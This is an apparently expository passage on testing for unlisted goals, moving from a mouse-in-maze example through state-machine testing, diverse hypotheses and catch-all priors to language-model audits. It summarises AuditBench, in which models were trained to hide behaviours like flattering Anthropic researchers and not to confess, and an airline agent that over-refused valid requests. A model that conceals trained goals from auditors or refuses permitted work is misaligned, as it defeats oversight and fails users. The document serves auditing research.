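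The last step is there because a device can produce the right output but move to the wrong state. Tests that use every transition once can miss such a fault. Chow found a subtle sequencing error in a design for a process control system. Tests of every transition, or of every two transitions in a row, could have missed it. The design had five states and four inputs, and the method took 48 test sequences when Chow allowed for no extra states.

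With $n$ states in the model and $l$ possible inputs, the number of test sequences is at most proportional to

$$n^2\, l^{\,k+1}$$

according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022). Each extra state therefore multiplies the cost by the number of inputs. For Chow's process control system, allowing for five extra states would raise the 48 sequences to about 49,000.

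"Go to the cheese" requires no memory, so its model has a single state, and the four test situations are the inputs. In this simple case, the investigator only needs to try all $4^{k+1}$ sequences of $k+1$ runs. The mouse that waits for the third suitable run has two extra states, so the 64 sequences of three runs are certain to include the one that reveals it. If the mouse waited for the tenth suitable run, the investigator would have to try over a million sequences.

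Choosing better tests can't avoid this growth. For any sequence, there can be a device that works like a combination lock and responds only to that sequence, so tests that leave out the sequence will miss the device.

Chow's method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. With a 5% slip rate, about 9 of the 64 sequences would include a slip, and the investigator would have to rerun them. The method also assumes a value for $k$, which Chow left to human judgment and set to zero in all three of his applications. Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small value is unrealistic, because each extra yes-or-no variable in a device can double its number of states. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware always limits the number of states, but that this limit is far too large for practical testing.

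Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the device lies within $k$ inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. Their example is a model of a TCP server, software that manages internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. Allowing for two extra states admits devices with at most 57 states, while allowing for states up to two inputs away admits devices with up to 9,309. They prove that Chow's method and several others already catch every fault under the new assumption, so these methods guarantee more than engineers knew. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider family of machines.

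The result doesn't hold for every method. For a two-state model of a turnstile, one method produces five test sequences that catch any fault in a device with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five tests, even though each of its states is within one input of a familiar one. Inserting a coin, pushing the bar, and then doing both again reveals the fault. Two sets of tests can therefore give the same guarantee under one assumption but different guarantees under another.

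A language model's next reply can depend on everything said earlier in the conversation. Suppose an investigator sorts user messages into 100 types and treats the expected behavior as needing no memory. A test suite that allows for three extra states would then need 100 million conversations of four messages each. This kind of coverage seems practical only for systems with few inputs, or for deviations that develop within two or three steps.

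### Groups of similar situations

When nobody can name the factors that matter, a program can group situations by how similar they look. Testing every group prevents the missed-cluster effect that Schütze and colleagues found in text classification. The method in Dasgupta and Hsu's *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008) doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It arranges the data in a tree, from one cluster containing everything down to individual items, and then requests labels for randomly chosen items. It splits clusters that turn out to have mixed labels and directs most later requests away from clusters that look nearly pure. At the end, it gives every item the majority label of its cluster.

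If the data form $m$ nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to $m$. For the simplest version, which samples clusters in proportion to their size, Dasgupta and Hsu prove that the total error is at most about three times that of the best division into clusters, plus a tolerance $\eta$. The number of labels grows with $m/\eta$. The method can therefore miss a group of unusual items that makes up less than $\eta$ of the data and still meet the guarantee.

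An investigator looking for rare deviations could require at least one test in every cluster. Suppose the mouse deviates in 0.1% of situations, and these situations form one of 50 clusters. Fifty tests, one per cluster, are then certain to find a deviation, while random sampling would need 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of finding one. But if the same situations are scattered through a cluster that makes up 10% of the total, they are only 1% of that cluster. Twenty tests there would have an 82% chance of finding no deviations, and the investigator would then probably move on.

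Dasgupta and Hsu give an example of the harm in moving on too soon. In one cluster, 5% of the items have the minority label, and in another of equal size, 50% do. Their adaptive rule samples the second cluster ten times as often, even though splitting it further may achieve nothing and splitting the first might isolate the 5% completely. They show that the result can't be much worse than the best division, but they measure overall accuracy, whereas an investigator looking for an unlisted goal needs to find the 5%.

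### Searching for confident mistakes

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses groups of inputs to look for cases in which a classifier is confident but wrong. In its example, a classifier learns to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the classifier later labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Checking the pictures on which the classifier is least confident won't reveal this error, because it is confident about white dogs.

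The program groups items with similar features and similar confidence scores, then has a person check one item from every group. After that, it favors groups where it has found many mistakes, but keeps returning to groups it has sampled little. An investigator could do the same with test situations, counting as a mistake any behavior that the leading candidate didn't predict. The first pass would include situations where all the candidates agree.

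Lakkaraju and colleagues state that this method assumes mistakes clump together and the available features can describe the clumps. If the features can't, no program can use the mistakes found so far to find others, and the search does no better than a random one. The grouping program needs color as a feature to group the white dogs, just as it would need the state of the exit to find our mouse.

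A program that gets the same credit for every mistake may keep collecting near-duplicates from one group. Bansal and Weld therefore proposed a score in 2018 that rewards spread. If $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence about item $x$, and $S$ is the set of mistakes found so far, the score is

$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. Each item contributes more if it is close to a known mistake, and items about which the classifier is confident count for more.

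Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, showed that this score can reward the wrong search. They compared the program designed to maximize it with the much simpler strategy of checking the items the classifier was least sure about. With 100 checks per search, the simple strategy scored higher on all four datasets. It found more mistakes because uncertain predictions are often wrong, and each mistake earned credit for any confident predictions nearby. For example, finding a mistake made with 66% confidence earns almost full credit for a similar item with 99% confidence, even if the classifier is right about that item.

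Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, instead divide the number of mistakes found by the number that the confidence scores predict. If a classifier is 80% confident about each of 100 items, it should be wrong about 20 of them. A search that finds 20 mistakes therefore has a ratio of 1 and has discovered no particular weakness. Their search picks images whose predicted label changes after smaller pixel changes than is usual at that level of confidence. It found mistakes at a higher rate than the confidence scores implied.

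The same correction is useful in the mouse example. If the investigator scores 40 tests by how widely the surprises are spread, two slips in different corners of the maze could look like good coverage, even though the 5% slip rate predicts about two. Eight surprises, however, would be worth investigating wherever they occurred.

### Variety in test suites for language models

Developers of tests for language models also group similar tests to avoid repetition. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by correcting misinformation. For each of six behaviors, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate tests, and a validation step kept the 2,000 best. A program then sorted these into 500 clusters by the meaning of their text and kept the most central test from each.

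The researchers measured the variety of the tests using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two texts that a program represents in the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average between pairs of tests was 0.020 to 0.048, so the tests were highly diverse by this measure. But all of them are in English and consist of a single user message, so none could show a behavior that appears only later in a conversation. Keeping the most central test of each cluster also discards the unusual ones at the edges. This is sensible for the benchmark's purpose of comparing typical behavior across assistants, but less so for finding an unlisted goal.

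A low average similarity shows that the tests differ from each other, but not that they differ in a way that affects the system's behavior. For example, 500 questions on 500 subjects would have a low average similarity even if the system's behavior depended entirely on whether it had access to a bank account and none of the questions gave it access to one.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) measured how many known defects a varied test suite would detect in an airline's customer service agent built on a GPT-5.6 model. Another GPT-5.6 model read the airline's policy, extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each: an ordinary case, an edge case and one in which a harmless customer pressures the agent. It also invented eight customer personalities. The 90 scenarios covered every combination of requirement and scenario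 type.

Yadav then introduced seven defects one at a time, for example by removing the tool for canceling reservations or deleting a policy rule. The suite counted as detecting a defect if the share of scenarios the agent passed fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. It detected one of the seven defects, while a set of 50 tasks written by people detected none.

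Much of this failure was predictable from simple arithmetic. Suppose a suite has $N$ scenarios and a defect affects only some of them. If the agent passed $b$ of the affected scenarios before the change, the defect itself can lower the pass rate by at most

$$\frac{b}{N}$$

since the worst it can do is make the agent fail all $b$. Yadav calls this the ceiling, and anyone can calculate it from the original results before introducing the defect. The cancellation tool mattered in 12 of the 90 scenarios. The agent had passed 8 of them, so the ceiling was $8/90$, or 8.9 points. Without the tool it failed all 8, and the suite still didn't count this as a defect because the threshold was 10 points. Four of the five defects whose effects Yadav could trace to particular scenarios had a ceiling at or below the threshold.

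Adding scenarios unrelated to the defect doesn't help, because it raises $N$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The effect is easier to see when the affected scenarios are examined separately. Among the 12 that involved cancellation, the pass rate fell by 67 points. Similarly, one trip through the exit with the cheese would barely change an average over 90 tests, which is another reason to compare each result with a prediction.

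The deleted rule concerned cancellations within 24 hours of booking. None of the 90 scenarios involved it, so even a perfect reading of every conversation could not have shown the effect of deleting it. The model that wrote the scenarios had access to the policy document and filled every cell of its grid, but no cell covered this rule. The rule did come up in 13 of the 50 tasks written by people. The agent did better on those tasks after the rule was deleted, apparently because it had been applying the rule too broadly and refusing valid requests.

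The suite detected only one defect, which made the agent always transfer customers to a human. Only 9 of the 90 scenarios mentioned transfers, but the defect lowered the pass rate by 14 points because it changed the agent's behavior in many kinds of conversations. In a partial repeat with a retail agent, neither suite had a test about transfers, so the ceiling for this defect was zero. The human-written tasks still detected it, with a drop of 17 points. The ceiling therefore limits only the effects that the investigator can trace through the suite's own categories. A defect outside those categories may be easy to see if it affects behavior broadly, and a goal that changed a system's behavior everywhere would be similarly easy to see.

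The results also depended on how the suite judged a conversation. Some checks covered only the final state of the airline's or shop's records, so an agent that did nothing except transfer the customer passed whenever the right outcome was to leave the records alone. In the retail scenarios, these checks showed no change, while a language model that read the conversations recorded a drop of 20 points.

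Yadav also compared suites of 30 scenarios each. The suite with only ordinary cases detected none of the seven defects. Of the 20 suites drawn from all three scenario types, 5 detected the forced transfers, and any other defect was detected only once. Edge cases and pushy customers probably gave the agent more occasions to transfer someone. But the mixed suites also covered a different set of requirements, so scenario type may not explain the whole difference. Varying the customers' personalities gave no clear result.

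This was a small pilot. Each type of defect appeared once in the airline test, and only two were repeated for retail. Each scenario ran once per version of the agent, and the same model played the agent, the customer and the judge. Yadav later reran each human-written cancellation task three times. The agent never again passed two of the three it had originally passed, so some of the baseline results were luck. Writing the scenarios and running the 1,420 conversations cost about $7, so a larger study with many repeats should be affordable.

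Yadav suggests grouping conversations by what the agent does, such as which tools it uses and whether it transfers the customer, as well as by what the scenario is about. The pilot didn't test this. For the mouse, this grouping would mean separately counting runs that end outside the maze. Such a count can reveal an unexpected action even if nobody guessed its cause, but only if some test provokes the action.

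### Listing factors instead of goals

A coverage requirement relies on an assumption about factors, states or groups instead of the assumption that the true goal is on a list of candidates. The table compares the results for four mice, each of which carries the cheese out under a different condition. A "yes" means that the tests are certain to include that condition. The arrays use the ten factors above and reset the mouse's memory before every test. The sequences use the original four situations.

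| When the mouse carries the cheese out | 6 tests, all pairs | 12 tests, all triples | 64 sequences of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner, exit open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with no wall around the corner | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, on the third such run in a row | No | No | Yes |
| The same, with a smell that nobody listed | No | No | No |

The sequences include the wall condition because none of the four original situations has a wall. If the mouse deviated only when some other listed factor was on, such as factor J, the 12-test array would detect it but the 64 sequences would not.

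Moving the assumption from goals to factors helps when the factors are easier to list. In a simulated maze, the investigator can read the program that generates the levels and list every setting it can change. Someone testing an agent can likewise list all its tools and permissions. Nobody can make a similar list of every goal a system might have. A single pair of settings could also trigger many different goals. With the exit open and the cheese in the corner, the mouse might leave, hide the cheese or refuse to move, and an investigator watching that one test would see any of these.

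Coverage requirements help much less when the factors come from the same people or document as the candidate goals, because both lists may then leave out exits. An open-ended conversation has no program to read for a full list of factors, which might include the language, the date, the user's apparent job or a turn of phrase.

An investigator can rely less on the list by fixing only the listed factors in each test and randomizing everything else. The 12-test array would still cover all triples of the ten factors, and the mouse would sometimes encounter the unlisted smell, provided the test environment can produce it.

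## Would a more varied list of candidate goals protect instead?

Instead of adding a coverage requirement, an investigator could keep choosing tests where the candidate goals disagree, but change the list so that the candidates agree in fewer situations. One way is to generate candidates that fit all past behavior but disagree about new situations. Another is to add a catch-all hypothesis that stands for "none of the above".

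### Candidates trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the same problem in image classifiers. Suppose every training photo of a cow has grass in the background and every photo of a camel has sand. A classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background, and both would label the training photos perfectly. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate hypothesis. It uses the labeled photos and also unlabeled photos from the new setting, which might include cows in the desert. Training minimizes

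$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(p_i \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labeled photos. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled photos, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third compares how often a head gives each label, $p_i$, with the shares $p$ that the researchers expect, so that no head gives every photo the same label. Lee and colleagues use mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always reversed another's answers would disagree on every photo while relying on the same features.

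"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on photos of birds in which the background matched the type of bird in every training example. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. To find out which head is right, DivDis uses labels for the photos on which the heads differ most. Choosing photos at random is simpler and lets people label them in advance, but it takes more labels because the heads will probably agree on some of the photos.

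To apply the objective to the maze, we record only whether the mouse ends up in the corner. Suppose the first candidate is "go to the cheese", the unlabeled set contains all four test situations equally often, and the expected share of corner outcomes is one half. A second candidate, "go to the corner only if the exit is shut", fits the training record and satisfies the other two terms exactly. A related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) would look for a candidate that differs from the first in every untested situation.

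| Test situation | "Go to the cheese" | Independent candidate | Candidate that differs everywhere | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner, exit shut | Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Cheese in corner, exit open | Corner | Not corner | Not corner | Not corner (leaves with the cheese) |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit shut | Not corner | Corner | Corner | Not corner |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit open | Not corner | Not corner | Corner | Not corner |

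Neither generated candidate describes the mouse correctly, but adding either one to the list makes the predictions differ in the revealing situation, so that situation becomes a disagreement test. A false candidate can therefore help us choose tests, as long as it predicts something different from the others in a revealing situation.

The protection may not last, though, because a test in another situation can eliminate the generated candidate first, as happened earlier with the candidate about exits. To maintain the protection, the investigator would have to generate new candidates after every result that fit all the results so far but predict different behavior in some untested situation.

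The objective can also exclude a true hypothesis. "Go to the corner" predicts the corner in all four situations, so the third term penalizes it, even though Langosco and colleagues' mouse did go to the corner.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the results depend heavily on the unlabeled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading cue was right for half of the unlabeled examples, while the method from *Agree to Disagree* worked best when the cue was always wrong. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two hypotheses didn't meaningfully improve results. If the cue is right for every unlabeled example, forcing the heads to disagree on those examples can't separate the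 cue from the truth. Similarly, if the exit is shut in all of the investigator's unlabeled mazes, nothing in training pushes the candidates to disagree about open exits.

### Two reward hypotheses for CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to goals, using the platform game of the same name, in which Langosco and colleagues' system ran to the right-hand end of the level instead of going for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues trained a system on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, so the trained system probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

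They then had an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their method, ACE, compared data from this exploration with the training record and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another version, which received no human answer and pursued the average of the two rewards, got it in 65.42%.

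The further training used levels with randomly placed coins, which the original system had never trained on, so some of the improvement may come from practice on such levels. The paper also gives few details of ACE, which is proprietary. Still, the method produced the right pair of hypotheses without anyone writing them down.

It could do so because the 50 levels separated the coin from the right-hand end. Those levels presumably all had solid end walls, so they couldn't distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall at the end", which Langosco and colleagues did with a permeable wall. The person answering ACE's question also had to choose one of the two images and couldn't say that both hypotheses were wrong.

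Later methods change how the candidates disagree or what data they need. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues look for concepts that fit the training data but disagree on only some new inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need a separate set of unfamiliar examples. *DIVERSE* adds small adjustable layers to a trained image classifier and searches their settings for versions that are as accurate as the original but make different predictions. These methods could give an investigator more candidates, but the candidates would still differ only in ways that the data and the network allow.

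### Language models that write the candidates

A language model can propose goals in ordinary words, so its candidates aren't limited to combinations of a fixed set of features. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes hypotheses both as short descriptions and as Python programs, which make exact predictions. After each result, the language model revises some of the hypotheses, and the system reweights them using Bayes' rule. The language model also proposes a limited number of experiments, and the system runs the one with the highest expected information gain over the current hypotheses.

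The list can therefore grow, but mostly when a result doesn't fit the old list. If every disagreement test gives the result that "go to the cheese" predicts, nothing in the results prompts the language model to write a candidate about exits. Early results can also have too much influence. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is "numbers around 30", and they stick with this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which fit "multiples of three" better. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' program makes the same mistake, which is a success for a model of human reasoning but not something an investigator would want.

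*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes two robotics methods that could be combined in a similar way. In one, a language model adds and removes goals during a conversation with a person. The other steers the robot toward states where the candidate goals predict the most different next steps. Combining them would make the list open-ended, but the robot would still avoid situations where all the goals currently on the list predict the same next step.

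A longer list doesn't help if all the candidates share the same wrong assumption. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about which restaurants an agent prefers, and the researchers used the agent's movements between rooms to weigh them. If the agent were avoiding somebody instead, all 20 would be wrong, and so would another 20 about restaurants. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows how a wrong assumption affects test selection, using a simple classifier that has learned a misleading pattern. The classifier is confidently wrong about a large region, so active learning never selects points there for labeling. It selects uncertain points that the classifier already gets right.

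Asking the language model for candidates that predict different behavior in a particular situation would probably work better than asking for more candidates. For example, the investigator could show it the maze with the cheese in the corner and the exit open, and ask what goal would make the mouse do something other than go to the corner. But then the investigator has already chosen the situation and could test the mouse in it instead.

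### One catch-all for everything

An investigator can add a catch-all hypothesis without having to imagine the missing goal. Suppose the mouse can end a run in the corner, at or through the exit, elsewhere in the maze, or still wandering. The investigator gives a weight of 0.45 to each of "cheese" and "corner" and 0.1 to the catch-all, under which all four outcomes are equally likely in any situation. We ignore slips for now.

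In an agreement test, the outcome that both listed goals predict has a pooled probability of $0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925$, and each of the other three outcomes has a probability of 0.025. The entropy is 0.50 bits. If the investigator knew which hypothesis was true, the outcome would be uncertain only under the catch-all, where the entropy is 2 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty would be $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ bits. The test is therefore worth about $0.50 - 0.2 = 0.30$ bits instead of zero. A test on which the two listed goals differ is worth about 1.09 bits, so it still ranks first.

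More generally, if the catch-all has weight $w$, an agreement test is worth

$$v(w) = -\left(1-\tfrac{3w}{4}\right)\log_2\left(1-\tfrac{3w}{4}\right) - \tfrac{3w}{4}\log_2\tfrac{w}{4} - 2w$$

and the weight after the mouse does what the listed goals predict is

$$w' = \frac{w/4}{1 - 3w/4}$$

| Agreement tests passed | Weight on the catch-all | Value of another agreement test (bits) |
|---|---|---|
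| 0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

After any two passed tests, the investigator is more than 99% sure that the list is complete. Repeating the same test counts as much as running a different one, because this catch-all predicts random behavior in every situation. Training runs count too, so if the investigator had given the catch-all its probability of 0.1 before training, ten ordinary runs with the cheese in the corner and the exit shut would have cut that probability to about one in nine million.

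For the same reason, the catch-all doesn't direct the investigator to anything new. Once a disagreement test has eliminated "corner", every test is worth 0.20 bits, including a repeat of the one just run. An investigator who breaks ties at random and stops when no test is worth at least 0.01 bits will run three more tests and have about a 58% chance of trying the revealing situation.

The catch-all is more useful after a surprise has happened. In the earlier example with a 5% slip rate, five trips through the exit didn't change the weights on "cheese" and "corner". If slips are spread evenly over the three unpredicted outcomes, a catch-all with a starting weight of 0.1 would rise to 0.63 after one such trip and 0.96 after two.

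### A separate doubt for each kind of situation

Our mouse behaves as predicted in three of the four situations and deviates in only one. The investigator can allow for this by dividing the situations into kinds and giving the mouse a 0.1 probability of ignoring the listed goals in each kind. If it ignores them, all four outcomes are equally likely. The kinds are independent, so passing a test in one doesn't change the probability of a deviation in the others.

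If the four maze situations are separate kinds, the training record removes almost all doubt about the first and leaves the rest alone. The investigator's next three tests then follow from the values:

| Next test | Its value (bits) | Cheese in corner, exit open (bits) | Best repeat of an earlier test (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese elsewhere, exit shut | 1.09 | 0.30 | About 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, exit open | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
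| Cheese in corner, exit open | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the third test, the mouse takes the cheese out of the maze. The investigator has found the unlisted goal without guessing it, using the ordinary formula for expected information gain. This works only if information about hidden deviations counts toward a test's value. If the investigator only wants to know which listed goal is right, the third test again has zero value.

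When the candidates agree on 50 kinds of situation, each kind's first passed test lowers the value of testing that kind again from 0.30 to 0.12 bits and leaves untested kinds at 0.30. The investigator therefore tests every kind once before testing any kind twice. This coverage requirement follows here from the prior weights and isn't a separate rule.

It also has the weaknesses of a coverage requirement. If the investigator treats "cheese in the corner" as one kind, whether the exit is open or shut, the training record removes the doubt about the whole kind, and the revealing test drops to almost zero. As with clusters, narrower kinds require more tests, but a passed test in a broad kind can miss a deviation that affects only a few of its situations.

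The prior weights matter too. A 10% chance of a deviation in each of 50 independent kinds implies a 99.5% chance of at least one, which is more suspicion than most investigators would accept. Setting the overall chance to 10% gives each kind a weight of about 0.002 and a value of about 0.015 bits. The investigator would still test each kind once before repeating any, but someone who skips tests with a value below 0.02 bits wouldn't test any of them. Unequal weights also change the order. A kind with a weight of 0.1 gets two tests before a kind with a weight of 0.01 gets its first.

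Full independence is probably too strong an assumption. A system that behaves as predicted in 49 kinds of situations seems less likely to deviate in the fiftieth than one that nobody has tested. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains a less extreme alternative, which the biologist Haldane proposed in 1932. It assumes that a generalization either always holds or holds in some unknown share of cases, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. If each possibility starts with a probability of one half, $n$ confirming cases raise the probability that the generalization always holds to $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

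Suppose the investigator treats each kind as a case and gives the second possibility a starting weight of 0.1. After two kinds pass, its weight is 0.036, compared with 0.007 for the single catch-all. After 50 kinds pass, its weight is still about 0.002. The weight falls slowly enough that testing another kind still has some value.

In physics, *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) similarly gives each piece of evidence its own term for alternative explanations, including those nobody has thought of. The paper's imagined optimist and pessimist give these terms different weights. In the maze example, the weights also depend on the investigator's judgment.

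### What does "something else" predict?

All of this arithmetic assumes that the four outcomes are equally likely if the listed goals are wrong. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces a 1962 discussion in which statisticians argued about such assumptions. George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we don't know. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities would be vague, but he thought that including "something else" was workable as long as one could honestly consider it improbable.

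Dennis Lindley, whose measure of information the earlier sections use, thought Barnard's objection was irrelevant. He said that probabilities are always conditional, so the weights on the listed hypotheses assume that no other hypothesis is true, and people can add a good new one when they think of it. Barnard answered that people would then be comparing probabilities that depended on different lists. The investigator, for example, can't compare a weight of 0.9999 on "cheese" from a list of two goals with the same weight from a list of 200.

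The objection still affects practice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines several views of what consciousness requires. It considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory, but argues that it's unclear how much to reserve or what the theory would predict, and instead advises caution about the combined results.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that the catch-all has no definite numbers and show how much reasoning is possible without them. In their example, a food inspector thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in a dirty one. All five dishes she tests are positive, which has a probability of only 0.00032 even in a dirty kitchen. She then considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If the three hypotheses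 start out equally probable, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, that hypothesis was part of the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose two ways to handle the catch-all. The "silent" version leaves it out and makes every probability conditional on the current list. The "vocal" version includes it but uses symbols for its unknown weight and predictions. In both versions, the inspector can compare the listed hypotheses because the unknown numbers cancel.

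Neither version helps much in choosing tests. Under the silent version, every agreement test has zero value, because the calculation assumes that the list is complete. Under the vocal version, the value of an agreement test depends on two unknown quantities, so the investigator can't compare it with other tests. The inspector noticed a problem because her tests gave a surprising result, but our investigator needs a reason to run the test that would give one.

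An investigator who wants to calculate therefore has to make up some numbers. The value of a first agreement test doesn't depend much on how many outcomes the catch-all allows. If the catch-all starts with a weight of 0.1, the value is 0.19 bits for two equally likely outcomes, 0.30 for four and 0.46 for a hundred. The catch-all's weight after a passed test varies far more, falling to 0.053, 0.027 or 0.001 respectively. An investigator who recorded the mouse's final position very finely would lose almost all doubt after one ordinary run, which is hard to justify. It's safer to use the made-up numbers to decide which kind of situation to test next than to treat the remaining weight as the real chance of an unlisted goal.

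In theory, an investigator could avoid the catch-all by starting with a class broad enough to contain any reasonable hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) does this and gives hypothesis $H$ the weight $2^{-K(H)}$, where $K(H)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agreement region would then be empty, because in every situation at least one hypothesis would predict different behavior. Adding an exception that takes ten more bits to describe would reduce a hypothesis's weight to about a thousandth of what it was. This would replace the arbitrary 0.1 with a preference for simple exceptions. But no program can compute $K$ in general, so an investigator would have to approximate it with a limited class of programs, which might again leave out exits.

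Savage's advice to keep the catch-all improbable also has a drawback. In a reply to a comment, *G.A. Barnard* objects that a small starting weight could take a long time to grow large enough to prompt a search for new theories. With a 5% slip rate and a starting weight of 0.001, one trip through the exit raises the catch-all to only 1.5%, two raise it to 18%, and three to 77%. The investigator could run three tests in the maze, but would still be 98.5% confident in the list after the first and might not run the other two.

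## How well do current audits of language models cover unlisted goals?

Auditors of language models, who may be people or other language models, rarely calculate expected information gain. They think of ways the model might misbehave and write prompts to check for them. The argument about agreement regions therefore applies to audits only by analogy. The auditor's suspicions still largely determine which situations get tested, as the candidate list did in the maze. But no formula gives any prompt a value of zero, and a model's free-form reply can reveal something the auditor wasn't looking for.

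### Fourteen hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated investigator finds a behavior hidden in a model. The researchers trained 14 behaviors into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many replies. Others need a particular context. For example, one behavior is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. The researchers taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models.

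The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It questioned the target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
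| Varied text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied contexts in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts with the start of the target's reply already written | 51.6% |

Petri is an open-source program that expands short scenario descriptions into long conversations with a target model. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute its weak result to its default scenarios, which mostly give the target a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage and were not designed to cover every kind of bad behavior.

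The summaries helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the investigator recognized a model that gives in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. But it recognized a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The suspicions listed in the summaries had directed the testing away from behavior that ordinary questions would have revealed.

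The model that favored Anthropic researchers is the closest case to our mouse. It treats most users normally, and an investigator has no particular reason to claim to work at Anthropic, so ordinary chat rarely exposed the behavior. When the investigator could make the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another. The revealing situation came from traces of the model's training, so nobody had to think of it first.

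Such traces may be unusually strong in these models. The text-fragment tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Given its overall average, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may continue a fragment with text like those documents, but a goal that arose by accident would not come from such documents.

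The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. The investigator also had an advantage over a real auditor in knowing that there was a hidden behavior to find.

### Variety or number?

The three successful tools use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. The two setups differ in how varied the inputs are, how many there are and how much the investigator uses the technique. For example, the investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

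The number of conversations alone probably doesn't explain this. Petri ran about 318 conversations with each target, and its summaries still didn't help overall. But the investigator saw only the 50 conversations that a judge model had rated most concerning or bizarre. That selection would tend to leave out mild behavior, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

The variety and number of prompts also depend on each other because, as with random tests, extra prompts usually reveal more when they cover new situations than when they repeat old ones. Separating the two effects would require holding the number of prompts fixed and changing only how much they differ, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't do.

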